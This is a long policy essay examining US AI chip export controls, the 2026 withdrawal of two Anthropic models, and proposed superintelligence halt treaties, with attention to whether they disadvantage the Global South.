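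A later Cray sale to India collapsed. In a news report reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against nuclear proliferation, said that India's having to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the same deal a "horror story" for both American business and non-proliferation. A critic of colonialism would see the extra effort forced on India, which Milhollin counted as a success, as the injury. But the control did not keep India out of supercomputing permanently.

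India's way around the control would be harder to repeat with AI. C-DAC's engineers built PARAM by linking many small processors, which they could buy from the British company Inmos. Today's controls cover the processors themselves, including foreign-made ones that depend on American technology, so a country copying this approach would have to make its own advanced chips or buy them from China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

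In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, extended chip licensing to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups.

Companies in eighteen allied countries and territories could go on buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. These were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau required that the government have measures against diversion (the transfer of chips to a forbidden buyer) and that local companies be likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the US and its partners. The list included no country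 in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, but it also left out Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel.

At the other extreme, the Bureau kept its existing near-ban on sales to Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them all, including China, Russia and eight African countries, among them Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Congo is the clearest case of a country that provides raw material but is largely barred from buying the advanced product, because it supplies cobalt to the electronics industry. However, the restriction stems from the arms embargo, not from a policy on minerals.

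All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Brazil and the other 46 African countries. The Bureau set their quotas in "total processing performance", a measure of how much computation a chip can do. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) converts the main quotas into H100s, and the figures below use that conversion.

| Group | Chips for local companies | Weights of closed models trained above 10^26 FLOP |
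|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | No licence, after certification | No licence, with security conditions |
| Middle group | About 1,700 per company per year without a licence; about 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 with one; more for approved companies | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| 22 embargoed countries and Macau | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |

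A government could double its country's quota to about 100,000 chips by giving the US security assurances. A company in the middle group could also apply to become a "validated end user". If it met strict security and reporting requirements, it could build up about 40,000 chips per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country's quota. The Bureau said it set these ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

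American cloud companies had different limits. They could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the US, no more than a quarter outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A company with a million H100s could therefore place 70,000 in one such country, more than the country's basic quota. Kwet's objection to foreign-owned infrastructure applies more directly to this provision than to the quotas, because the provision made American ownership one of the easiest ways to get a large data centre.

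The controls on models covered the weights, or learned numbers, of closed models, whose developers do not publish them. Even an Indian company that trained such a model in India would need a US licence to send the weights abroad if it had used chips made with American technology. This provision probably looks the most like colonial rule, because a foreign government would be controlling what Indians could do with something they had made at home. The Bureau exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. It also imposed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, and presented this as the way for people everywhere to benefit from the most advanced systems.

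### Complaints and defences

India and Israel complained that the US had left them out of the favoured group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its analysts wanted a successor rule to give countries a clear path into that group, partly to reduce the perception that the policy would permanently exclude the Global South. Under the original rule, a country could earn a higher quota, but the Bureau described no way for it to earn ally status.

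Defenders of the rule could reply that very few Southern countries would have reached the quotas. Most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, and the first delivery under Cassava's deal in South Africa, about 3,000 chips, would have used 6% of the country's allowance. The quotas would also have allowed much larger training runs than most countries had ever carried out. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 50,000 of them could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Even the 1,700 chips that one company could buy each year without a licence could complete a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time, fifty times the size of the follower's run in the worked example on freezing advantages.

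This defence works for most of Africa but not for India. The Carnegie analysts expected India to reach its quota quickly, and Reliance's planned one-gigawatt site could power several hundred thousand H100s. The defence also covers only three years. The Bureau set no quotas beyond 2027 and promised to review the existing ones annually, so a government planning a domestic AI industry would have depended on decisions that Washington had not yet made.

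The other main defence is that the Bureau was trying to stop chips from being diverted to China. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and Epoch AI's estimates of the scale of smuggling suggest that the problem was real. The Carnegie analysts thought the licence exemption was too loose, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and buy 1,700 chips through each. They proposed lowering the limit to about 300.

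The risk of diversion can explain why the US would want to inspect buyers in Kenya or Malaysia, but it doesn't fully explain why a Kenyan company that had passed the inspection still had to stay a generation behind. The Bureau answered that some risk of theft remains even with a trusted buyer in an allied country, and that this risk matters most at the frontier. But it exempted companies in allied countries from the ceiling, so it must have been judging buyers' governments and alliances as well as the security of individual data centres.

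### Repeal before enforcement

The quotas never took effect because the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the repeal by saying the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports the same reasons.

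The last reason resembles the critics' complaint about hierarchy, but the Bureau presented it as harm to US diplomacy, not as a wrong to the countries concerned. The administration also kept the stricter controls on China and promised a replacement rule without saying what would be in it.

### Chip policy since the repeal

Since then, the US has dealt with countries more individually. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, an improved version of the H100, and similar chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive for use in the US. Sellers must also show that they are not diverting manufacturing capacity from American buyers. The rule therefore guarantees the US at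 least twice as many of each product as China, however many the manufacturer makes.

The United Arab Emirates has done much better. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence (*News and Updates*, 2026). The announcement cites the Emirates' military partnership with the US, its promise to prevent diversion, and its commitment to match its domestic investments with investments in American data centres.

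A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau justified the rule by saying these countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The main target is Chinese companies that rent chips abroad because they can't import them. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the rule will hurt those that train models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand.

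Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, to supply a data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

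The licence requirement for the five countries has an exception for buyers and users headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company that wants to equip a data centre in São Paulo must wait for Washington's permission, while an American competitor in the same city needs none, although the exporter has to report the sale. The Bureau can argue that American companies are easier to supervise and less likely to work for Chinese customers. But the exception gives them an advantage in Brazil's own market, which matches digital colonialism much more closely than a quota that Brazil might never have reached.

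According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the US never explained why it included Brazil. The newsletter's best guess is that the reason was a large data centre project at the port of Pecém, which TikTok plans to use. If that is right, one Chinese-linked project has affected chip buyers across the country. The Carnegie analysts had predicted in 2025 that controls on smuggling hotspots would push the trade elsewhere, perhaps to Latin America, and force the US to extend them to more countries. Under this approach, a country can lose access because of what Chinese companies do there, even if its own companies have done nothing wrong.

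### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US applied export controls to finished AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the American developer Anthropic a letter on 12 June about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide them to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the US and its own foreign employees.

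Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. It said the government had cited national security without giving specific details, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order.

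The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Accounts of the reason differ slightly. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials. Meanwhile, DW reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

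For users abroad, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it weakened one of the best defences of chip controls, which is that other countries can still use the most advanced models over the internet. The Commerce Department gave that assurance when it issued the Diffusion Rule, and seventeen months later it cut off the access overnight. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model. A hospital in Nairobi that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it without notice and had no say in when it came back.

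However, the order put a French bank and a Kenyan hospital in the same position, and in practice American users lost access too, so it does not fit a division between North and South. It is better evidence that everyone outside the US depends on American decisions than that the US treats former colonies especially badly.

### Who was behind, and who limited themselves

Of these controls, those on China fit the freeze argument best. The US has restricted China's access to chips for four years while not limiting the size of American training runs. This is close to the rule that widened the gap most in the worked example, but the real controls limit China less because it makes its own chips, smuggles others and may now buy some H200s.

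The Diffusion Rule would have worked differently in the middle group. If the largest clusters grow fivefold a year, a company whose permitted cluster is one year behind could come within a factor of five of the leaders. The United States would keep its lead, but a country that started 1,000 times behind could close nearly all of the gap. Cost, rather than the rule, would have stopped most companies in such a country from doing so. The critic's stronger complaint is that the Bureau had decided in advance that they could never catch up completely.

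The United States hardly limited itself. The Diffusion Rule restricted where American companies could put their chips but not how many they could own, and its requirement to keep at least half in the US helped concentrate compute there. The June 2026 order interrupted Americans' use of two models, but only as a side effect of blocking foreigners' access.

None of the affected countries had a vote either. The Bureau invited public comments on both the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule, and foreign governments and companies could submit them. But the November rule took effect before its comment period ended in January 2027.

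### Safety and national advantage

The Bureau had real safety reasons for the Diffusion Rule. It worried that advanced models could help people without expertise to make chemical or biological weapons, and that nobody could recall a model's weights once someone had stolen them. It wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. Limiting who has the technology makes sense if the danger is misuse, even if the country that invented it keeps developing it, but keeping AI systems in the US protects nobody, including Americans, if the danger is that developers will lose control of them.

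But the Bureau also wrote that national security required the US to keep its technological leadership in AI. As long as the US is ahead, a control that slows other countries serves both security and US leadership, so the control alone doesn't show which matters more. A better test is what the government does when the two aims conflict. In 2026 the US opened the way to selling China better chips, on conditions that protected American supply, and the Bureau's head said this would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This suggests that commercial advantage can outweigh at least some security concerns.

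The Carnegie analysts distinguished three goals of American policy: control of the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage over other governments. They suggested that Washington could use access to chips to win concessions from India, including lower trade barriers and a switch from Russian to American oil and gas, but warned against demanding too much. Still, a country that must change where it buys oil to get chips is under the kind of outside political and economic pressure that Kwet calls domination. The Emirates' deal shows that a country can benefit from such bargaining if it has money and military bases to offer, which most of the Global South lacks.

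### Chinese chips and open models

An excluded country can look for another supplier, as India did when it built PARAM. Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, but Chinese companies have few to spare while China itself is short of computing power. The Bureau also issued guidance warning industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, on the day it announced the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. Such a warning makes exclusion worse for a country that cannot get American chips. The Carnegie analysts argued that, in the longer run, other countries would have a strong incentive to support Chinese chip-making if it became their only reliable source.

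Open-weight models do more to reduce the exclusion. A developer in Lagos can download one and keep using it whatever the US government later decides. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed this. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so its controls would have narrowed as open models improved. When Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, foreign users could turn to Chinese open models, which the US government could not withdraw.

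Users of open models still depend on someone to publish better ones, and a user who relies on a Chinese company to release them for free has mostly changed suppliers rather than become independent. Users also need hardware. A Brazilian company can download the best open model without anyone's permission, but since November 2026 it has needed American permission to import the advanced Nvidia chips to run it on.

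## Halt treaties as a test of the charge

American export controls have restricted other countries far more than American developers, but a halt would have to bind American developers as well. No halt treaty is in force, so critics can judge only the wording of the proposals. Scholars of AI and colonialism have published very little about these proposals, so anyone making the charge of colonialism has to reconstruct it from what those scholars have written about other rules.

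### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the Statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

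The Statement exempts no country and does not mention compute, chips or existing models. In a press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Institute adds that AI tools could still help solve the world's most pressing problems.

A critic would probably ask whose buy-in counts. If "public" means the world's population, most of the people who would have to agree live in the Global South, so the condition would give them a great deal of influence. If it means the public of the developer's country, Americans could lift the prohibition for everyone. The Statement is a single sentence and understandably does not specify which public it means, but a treaty would have to.

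### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with commentary. The halt it proposes would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. MIRI accepts that governments currently lack the political will for it.

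An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They would decide by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work, and each could veto that body's decisions. The Council could admit more members, which MIRI expects to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. The 10^24 limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about 3 × 10^24. Within those limits, a developer planning a run above 10^22 must submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. It also needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and either can refuse. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

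Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models. The largest data centres could mostly stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. The relocation requirement is harder on countries with small clusters, including most of the Global South.

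MIRI's proposal would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise make the caps ineffective. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

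Countries that stay outside would find it very hard to buy chips. Members would need the technical body's approval to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and the body would refuse by default. It would approve chip sales between members by default. MIRI presents access to chips as the main incentive to join and suggests that the coalition could also offer security benefits. The coalition would use economic sanctions if incentives failed.

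A country that can already buy chips freely gains little from this offer, since joining only lets it keep the access it would lose by refusing. A country under American export controls might gain more. Congolese buyers, for example, now face a near-ban but would have a presumption of approval if their country joined. The draft does not oblige the US to drop its own controls, though, so this gain is far from certain.

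None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions developing countries or gives them an equivalent of the extra time and the fund they received under the Montreal Protocol. The nearest thing is in an appendix on how governments might reach the agreement in stages, which MIRI calls hypothetical. The appendix lists "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes. The draft does spare poorer members one cost, because only Executive Council members pay for the regular budget.

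### A university group with sixteen chips

Suppose a university group in Nairobi owns 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep without monitoring. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at half capacity on average the 16 chips together perform about 8 × 10^15. A run of 10^22 FLOP therefore takes about two weeks, and a run of 10^24 takes about four years. MIRI's figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast.

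The table compares the group with a leading laboratory that has 100,000 of the same chips.

| | University group, 16 chips | Leading laboratory, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | About two weeks | About three minutes |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | About four years | Under six hours |
| Where the chips may be | On campus, with no inspectors | In the existing data centre, with continuous monitoring |
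| Largest new run without permission | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Largest new run with permission | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Existing models it may run | Any it can download | Any it can download, plus its own |

The group may train whatever it likes for two weeks at a time. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a language model with about nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), which could be quite useful for translation into Swahili. The group may also run published models far larger than any it could train, and adapt them to local needs. Few adaptations would need close to 10^22 FLOP.

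To continue a run into a third week, the group would need the two foreign inspectors in Nairobi before starting. This is a real burden for a small department, and it would give Washington and Beijing a veto over a Kenyan research project. The technical body could exempt medical technology and other safe work, but either Council member could veto the exemption. If the group bought a seventeenth chip for the cluster, it would have to register the whole cluster and probably move it to a shared facility.

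The research restrictions may affect the group more than the caps. Researchers with few chips have a strong reason to look for ways to train models with much less computation, or across machines on several campuses. The draft could restrict both methods if they were good enough to help someone build superintelligence. It also forbids members to teach or publish banned research, so a lecturer in Nairobi might have to leave part of the subject out of a course.

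The laboratory gives up much more of what it planned to do, because it could exceed the ban's limit in an afternoon, while the group would need four years. But the laboratory would still have 6,250 times as many chips, and it could use them to sell access to the models it had already trained.

### Votes for other countries

Under MIRI's draft, Kenya could send a representative to the division that classifies research, attend a review conference every three years, suggest amendments and request an inspection of another country, but it could not vote on anything important. The Council could ignore Kenya's amendments, and both Council members would have to approve the inspection. This is much less than the role in drafting agreements that Okolo and Raji want for Global Majority countries.

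The Council's most important power is to amend the treaty for everyone by consensus. The US and China could therefore agree to raise the caps, or to restart development on terms that suited them both, and no other member could stop them. A member that objected could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit and any equipment for making advanced chips.

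MIRI replies that the Council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement can work without the US and China, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. Speed matters if a new training method could suddenly make the caps too high. But the draft already lets the head of the technical body change the limits for thirty days in an emergency, so speed does not explain why two countries should be able to rewrite the treaty. And if states earn a Council seat through power over AI, the prospect of a treaty gives an ambitious government a reason to build more data centres first.

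*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out another way to run a halt. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Much of the draft's wording is identical to that of MIRI's arrangement, including the training caps, the 16-chip limit and the presumption against selling to non-members, but it distributes power very differently.

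| | MIRI's agreement | The book's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council | US and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, with fair regional representation |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Mostly a simple majority, with no vetoes |
| Other members | No vote | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and adopts the budget |
| Who approves runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | An international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
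| Amendments | Council members agree | No member objects |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's |

The ten elected members of the Council could outvote the five permanent ones if they stayed together, and any country could block an amendment that would let the leaders restart alone. But poor countries would pay something towards the budget, and one government could block an amendment that nearly all the others wanted. The If Anyone Builds It draft also mentions help with "capacity-building", but only from voluntary contributions. Still, it shows that a treaty could give Southern countries a real say without loosening any of its limits on training. Their lack of a say is therefore an objection to MIRI's later design, not to halts in general.

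### What the leaders keep

By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using all of them, partly for the practical reason that many developers have published their models' weights and nobody can recall the copies. MIRI also judged in August 2025 that running the existing models did not pose much risk of bringing superintelligence closer.

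A critic can object that the leaders would keep models that nobody else may now build. The research restrictions make this worse. In the earlier comparison, better algorithms gradually eroded the advantage of an old model above the cap. At MIRI's estimate of threefold progress a year, a 100-to-1 advantage would disappear in a little over four years. If the restrictions worked, algorithms would improve much more slowly, and the old models could stay ahead for as long as the halt lasted.

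Published models reduce this advantage to the gap between the best open model and the best closed one. Nothing in the draft would narrow that gap, and members get access to models that others trained only if the owner agrees.

The rules on chips come even closer to grandfathering. The Council may limit the world's annual production of AI chips to whatever is needed to replace old ones and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". Such a limit, applied evenly, would roughly preserve the present distribution, in which five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A country that wanted to make its own chips would need the consent of both Council members to import the equipment. MIRI's list of steps governments could take today includes ensuring that chip development, hardware and supply chains "remain in a small group of countries". Fewer sites are easier to inspect,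 but this restriction also resembles what Chang describes as rich countries kicking away the ladder they climbed.

MIRI's best reply is that the countries leading in AI would give up the most. It lists the loss of the American technological lead among its plan's drawbacks, along with losses for industry and financial markets. It also explains that other countries cannot carry on because a Chinese company would catch up with the US in about six months if the US stopped alone. Even if China stopped too, a developer somewhere else would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years.

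The reply is right about the future. Under a halt, American companies would give up work that much of their value depends on, while most countries in the Global South would give up nothing they had planned to do. The reply is less convincing about the present, because the US would lose the chance to extend its lead but keep the best closed models and most of the chips to run them on.

Governments could reduce these advantages without weakening the halt. They could reserve new chips for countries that have few, since a monitored chip is no more dangerous in Kenya than in the United States. They could also require owners to withdraw their strongest closed models or offer them to all members on equal terms. Withdrawal may become necessary anyway. MIRI's judgement that existing models are safe to run is more than a year old, and MIRI warns that if developers built dangerous models before a treaty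 came into force, the treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The leaders would then lose much of what the draft lets them keep.

### Enforcement against weaker states

The draft permits any member to act against a country, a member or not, if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate.

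MIRI evidently foresaw that powerful states might abuse Protective Actions. The draft forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The Executive Council reviews each action, but it decides by consensus, so the US or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Either could also refuse an inspection of its own sites.

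The precedents MIRI cites are unlikely to reassure a critic. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, states with nuclear weapons or their allies attacked a state without them. Many people in the Global South will also remember 2003, when the US and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Evidence of a secret training run might be just as hard for outsiders to check.

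MIRI answers that force is a last resort, and that the treaty cannot exempt any country because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. This explains why the rules have to cover Kenya, but enforcement would still be unequal, because nobody could bomb an American or Chinese data centre without risking a nuclear war. The two powers would rely on their own intelligence services against each other, and MIRI suggests that they could install shutdown switches in each other's clusters. Other countries would have no such leverage over either of them. The draft also allows for technology that would let the Council disable members' chips remotely.

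Better drafting could help a little, for example by requiring a vote of all members before anyone used force, but it could not remove the difference in military power. The threat of force would weigh most on countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which are building very large data centres but have no seat on the Council. The poorest countries would be less exposed, because a country with a few thousand chips is an unlikely suspect.

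MIRI's proposal would also let the technical body inspect sensitive sites less intrusively, mainly to accommodate armed forces and intelligence agencies. Countries with the largest amount of secret computing would benefit most, and MIRI notes that members might see this as unfair.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A country can start a halt through national law without waiting for a treaty. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that legislators in the US and the UK have proposed bans on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law.

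The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the US. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

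The American pause would be almost the reverse of an export control, because the country with the most compute would begin by restricting its own companies. The pause would not apply to the Nairobi group, which would in any case need about forty years to reach 10^25 FLOP with its 16 chips. If other countries did not pause too, they would gain on the US for as long as the pause lasted.

But the bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and "policies such as export controls", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Other countries could negotiate the agreements, but the US government would decide on the export controls itself. Sanders and Casar do not list any limits on the use of those controls or promise access to countries that cooperate.

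The temporary pause could therefore end badly for other countries. Once the department began issuing charters, American companies could resume work on advanced systems short of superintelligence, while export controls meant to prevent superintelligence still kept chips from foreign competitors. The summary doesn't propose this outcome or rule it out. Congress could prevent it by allowing export controls only against foreign developers who exceeded the limits that applied to American ones.

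The sponsors describe a larger role for people outside the United States than the bill's mechanism gives them. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, Sanders argues that people "throughout the world" must determine the future of humanity together with Americans. But the bill's advisory board consists of AI experts, and the release and the summary mention no role for foreign governments except as parties to agreements.

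### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and "nuclear apartheid"

MIRI modelled parts of its draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members. The NPT recognises the US, Russia, the UK, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the NPT affirms their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all five still have their weapons.

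India never joined, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in his essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He argued that the five relied on nuclear weapons for their own security while treating the same weapons as a danger in Indian hands. In his view, the 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely had made their privilege permanent. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries. The word "apartheid" is a stretch, since the NPT does not classify states by race and China is one of the privileged five, but the treaty does set different rules for two classes of country.

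A halt has no such classes for superintelligence. It forbids the US and China, as well as India, from building it, and no country has any to keep because it doesn't exist yet. By Singh's standard, this is closer to universal disarmament than to the NPT. MIRI makes a similar distinction and compares its draft to the protocol that banned blinding laser weapons, which was also meant to stop a threat before it existed. The leading countries' duties would also start much sooner than under the NPT, in which the five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would have to obey the training caps from the start and register their chips within 120 days.

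For AI below superintelligence, the resemblance to the NPT is much closer. The leaders would keep models that others may not build, much as the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states kept their warheads. Two of those five would control MIRI's Council, and all five would have permanent seats under the If Anyone Builds It draft. The promise of peaceful use is also weaker than in the NPT, which calls it an "inalienable right". MIRI's preamble refers only to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, although its members would also have the presumption in favour of chip sales.

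India's later experience suggests how exceptions to such a system might work. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict trade in nuclear technology. In 2008, at the urging of the US, the group exempted India from its main restriction, though India still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. A small country without India's market or strategic value could hardly have expected the same treatment. MIRI's draft leaves less room for such favours, because a single exception could allow someone to build superintelligence.

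The comparison with the NPT becomes most worrying when a halt ends. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a long record of making AI systems safe and perhaps a single, globally monitored development project. But it leaves the details open, and under its draft the US and China would decide when the conditions had been met. They would also have most of the chips and many of the engineers. If they then built superintelligence before anyone else could, the world would have two classes of country after all, unless the treaty had already settled who would control the project and share in its benefits.

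## The case for a halt built on the same critique

A critic of AI colonialism who fears a world with two permanent classes of country could also argue for a halt, from the same concerns about power and consent:

1. Superintelligence would affect everyone on earth.
2. People outside the US and China have almost no say in whether anyone builds it.
3. They would share the risks but could not count on sharing the benefits.
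4. Imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is a form of domination, which anticolonial thinkers condemn.
5. Developers should therefore stop until those people have a real say and a secure share.

Like the freeze argument, this is a reconstruction. Several writers make parts of it, but few of them ask for a halt.

### The "perpetual technological cage"

The closest published version is *The perpetual technological cage*, a short forum post by someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatory might accept some risk if superintelligence would benefit all humanity, partly because it could help with other threats to human survival. But they think that, as things stand, everyone would share the risk while the benefits would go mainly to the US, China or both.

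The signatory predicts that whoever builds superintelligence first will stop others from following, by force if necessary, and compares this to the first nuclear powers' non-proliferation treaties. Those treaties restricted a means of destruction, but a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict invention. The US and China might offer other countries some money and technology for their cooperation, but could limit their progress forever.

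On this view, the leaders in AI would make their advantage permanent by building superintelligence, while a halt would keep open the possibility of catching up. This reverses the freeze argument, in which a halt makes the advantage permanent. The prediction rests on one historical comparison, with nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers failed to stop India from acquiring them. A government with superintelligence might be much better at enforcing its monopoly, though.

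The post doesn't mention colonialism. A commenter objected that it assumes superintelligence would obey its builders. The signatory agreed that losing control was the main danger, and explained that the post was about what would happen if developers solved that problem. The two dangers together make a stronger case for a halt. If developers lose control of superintelligence, everyone may die, and if they keep it, a few governments or companies may dominate everyone else. But developers could also keep control and share it widely, and the signatory seems willing to allow superintelligence under a global consensus.

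### Dangers that would reach the Global South

The first premise is easiest to defend for human extinction, but less extreme dangers could also reach people far from any AI laboratory. Abungu and colleagues consider AI that matches or surpasses humans at economically valuable work, a lower threshold than superintelligence. They expect it could leave Southern countries poorer, make their wars deadlier, strengthen dictators, manipulate people on a new scale, subordinate local cultures further, and cause mass death if its goals diverged from human values. Only the last of these requires AI to escape human control.

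Companies in rich countries send telemarketing and IT work to poorer ones because labour is cheap there. If AI did the work for less, those companies could bring it home, and robots might later have the same effect on manufacturing. Poorer countries would then lose one of their main advantages in world trade.

Abungu and colleagues come close to combining the safety and colonial arguments when they discuss mass death. They call mass casualties in the South "particularly unjust" when the cause is technology that the North developed and mainly benefits from. They add that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in many Southern communities' traditions.

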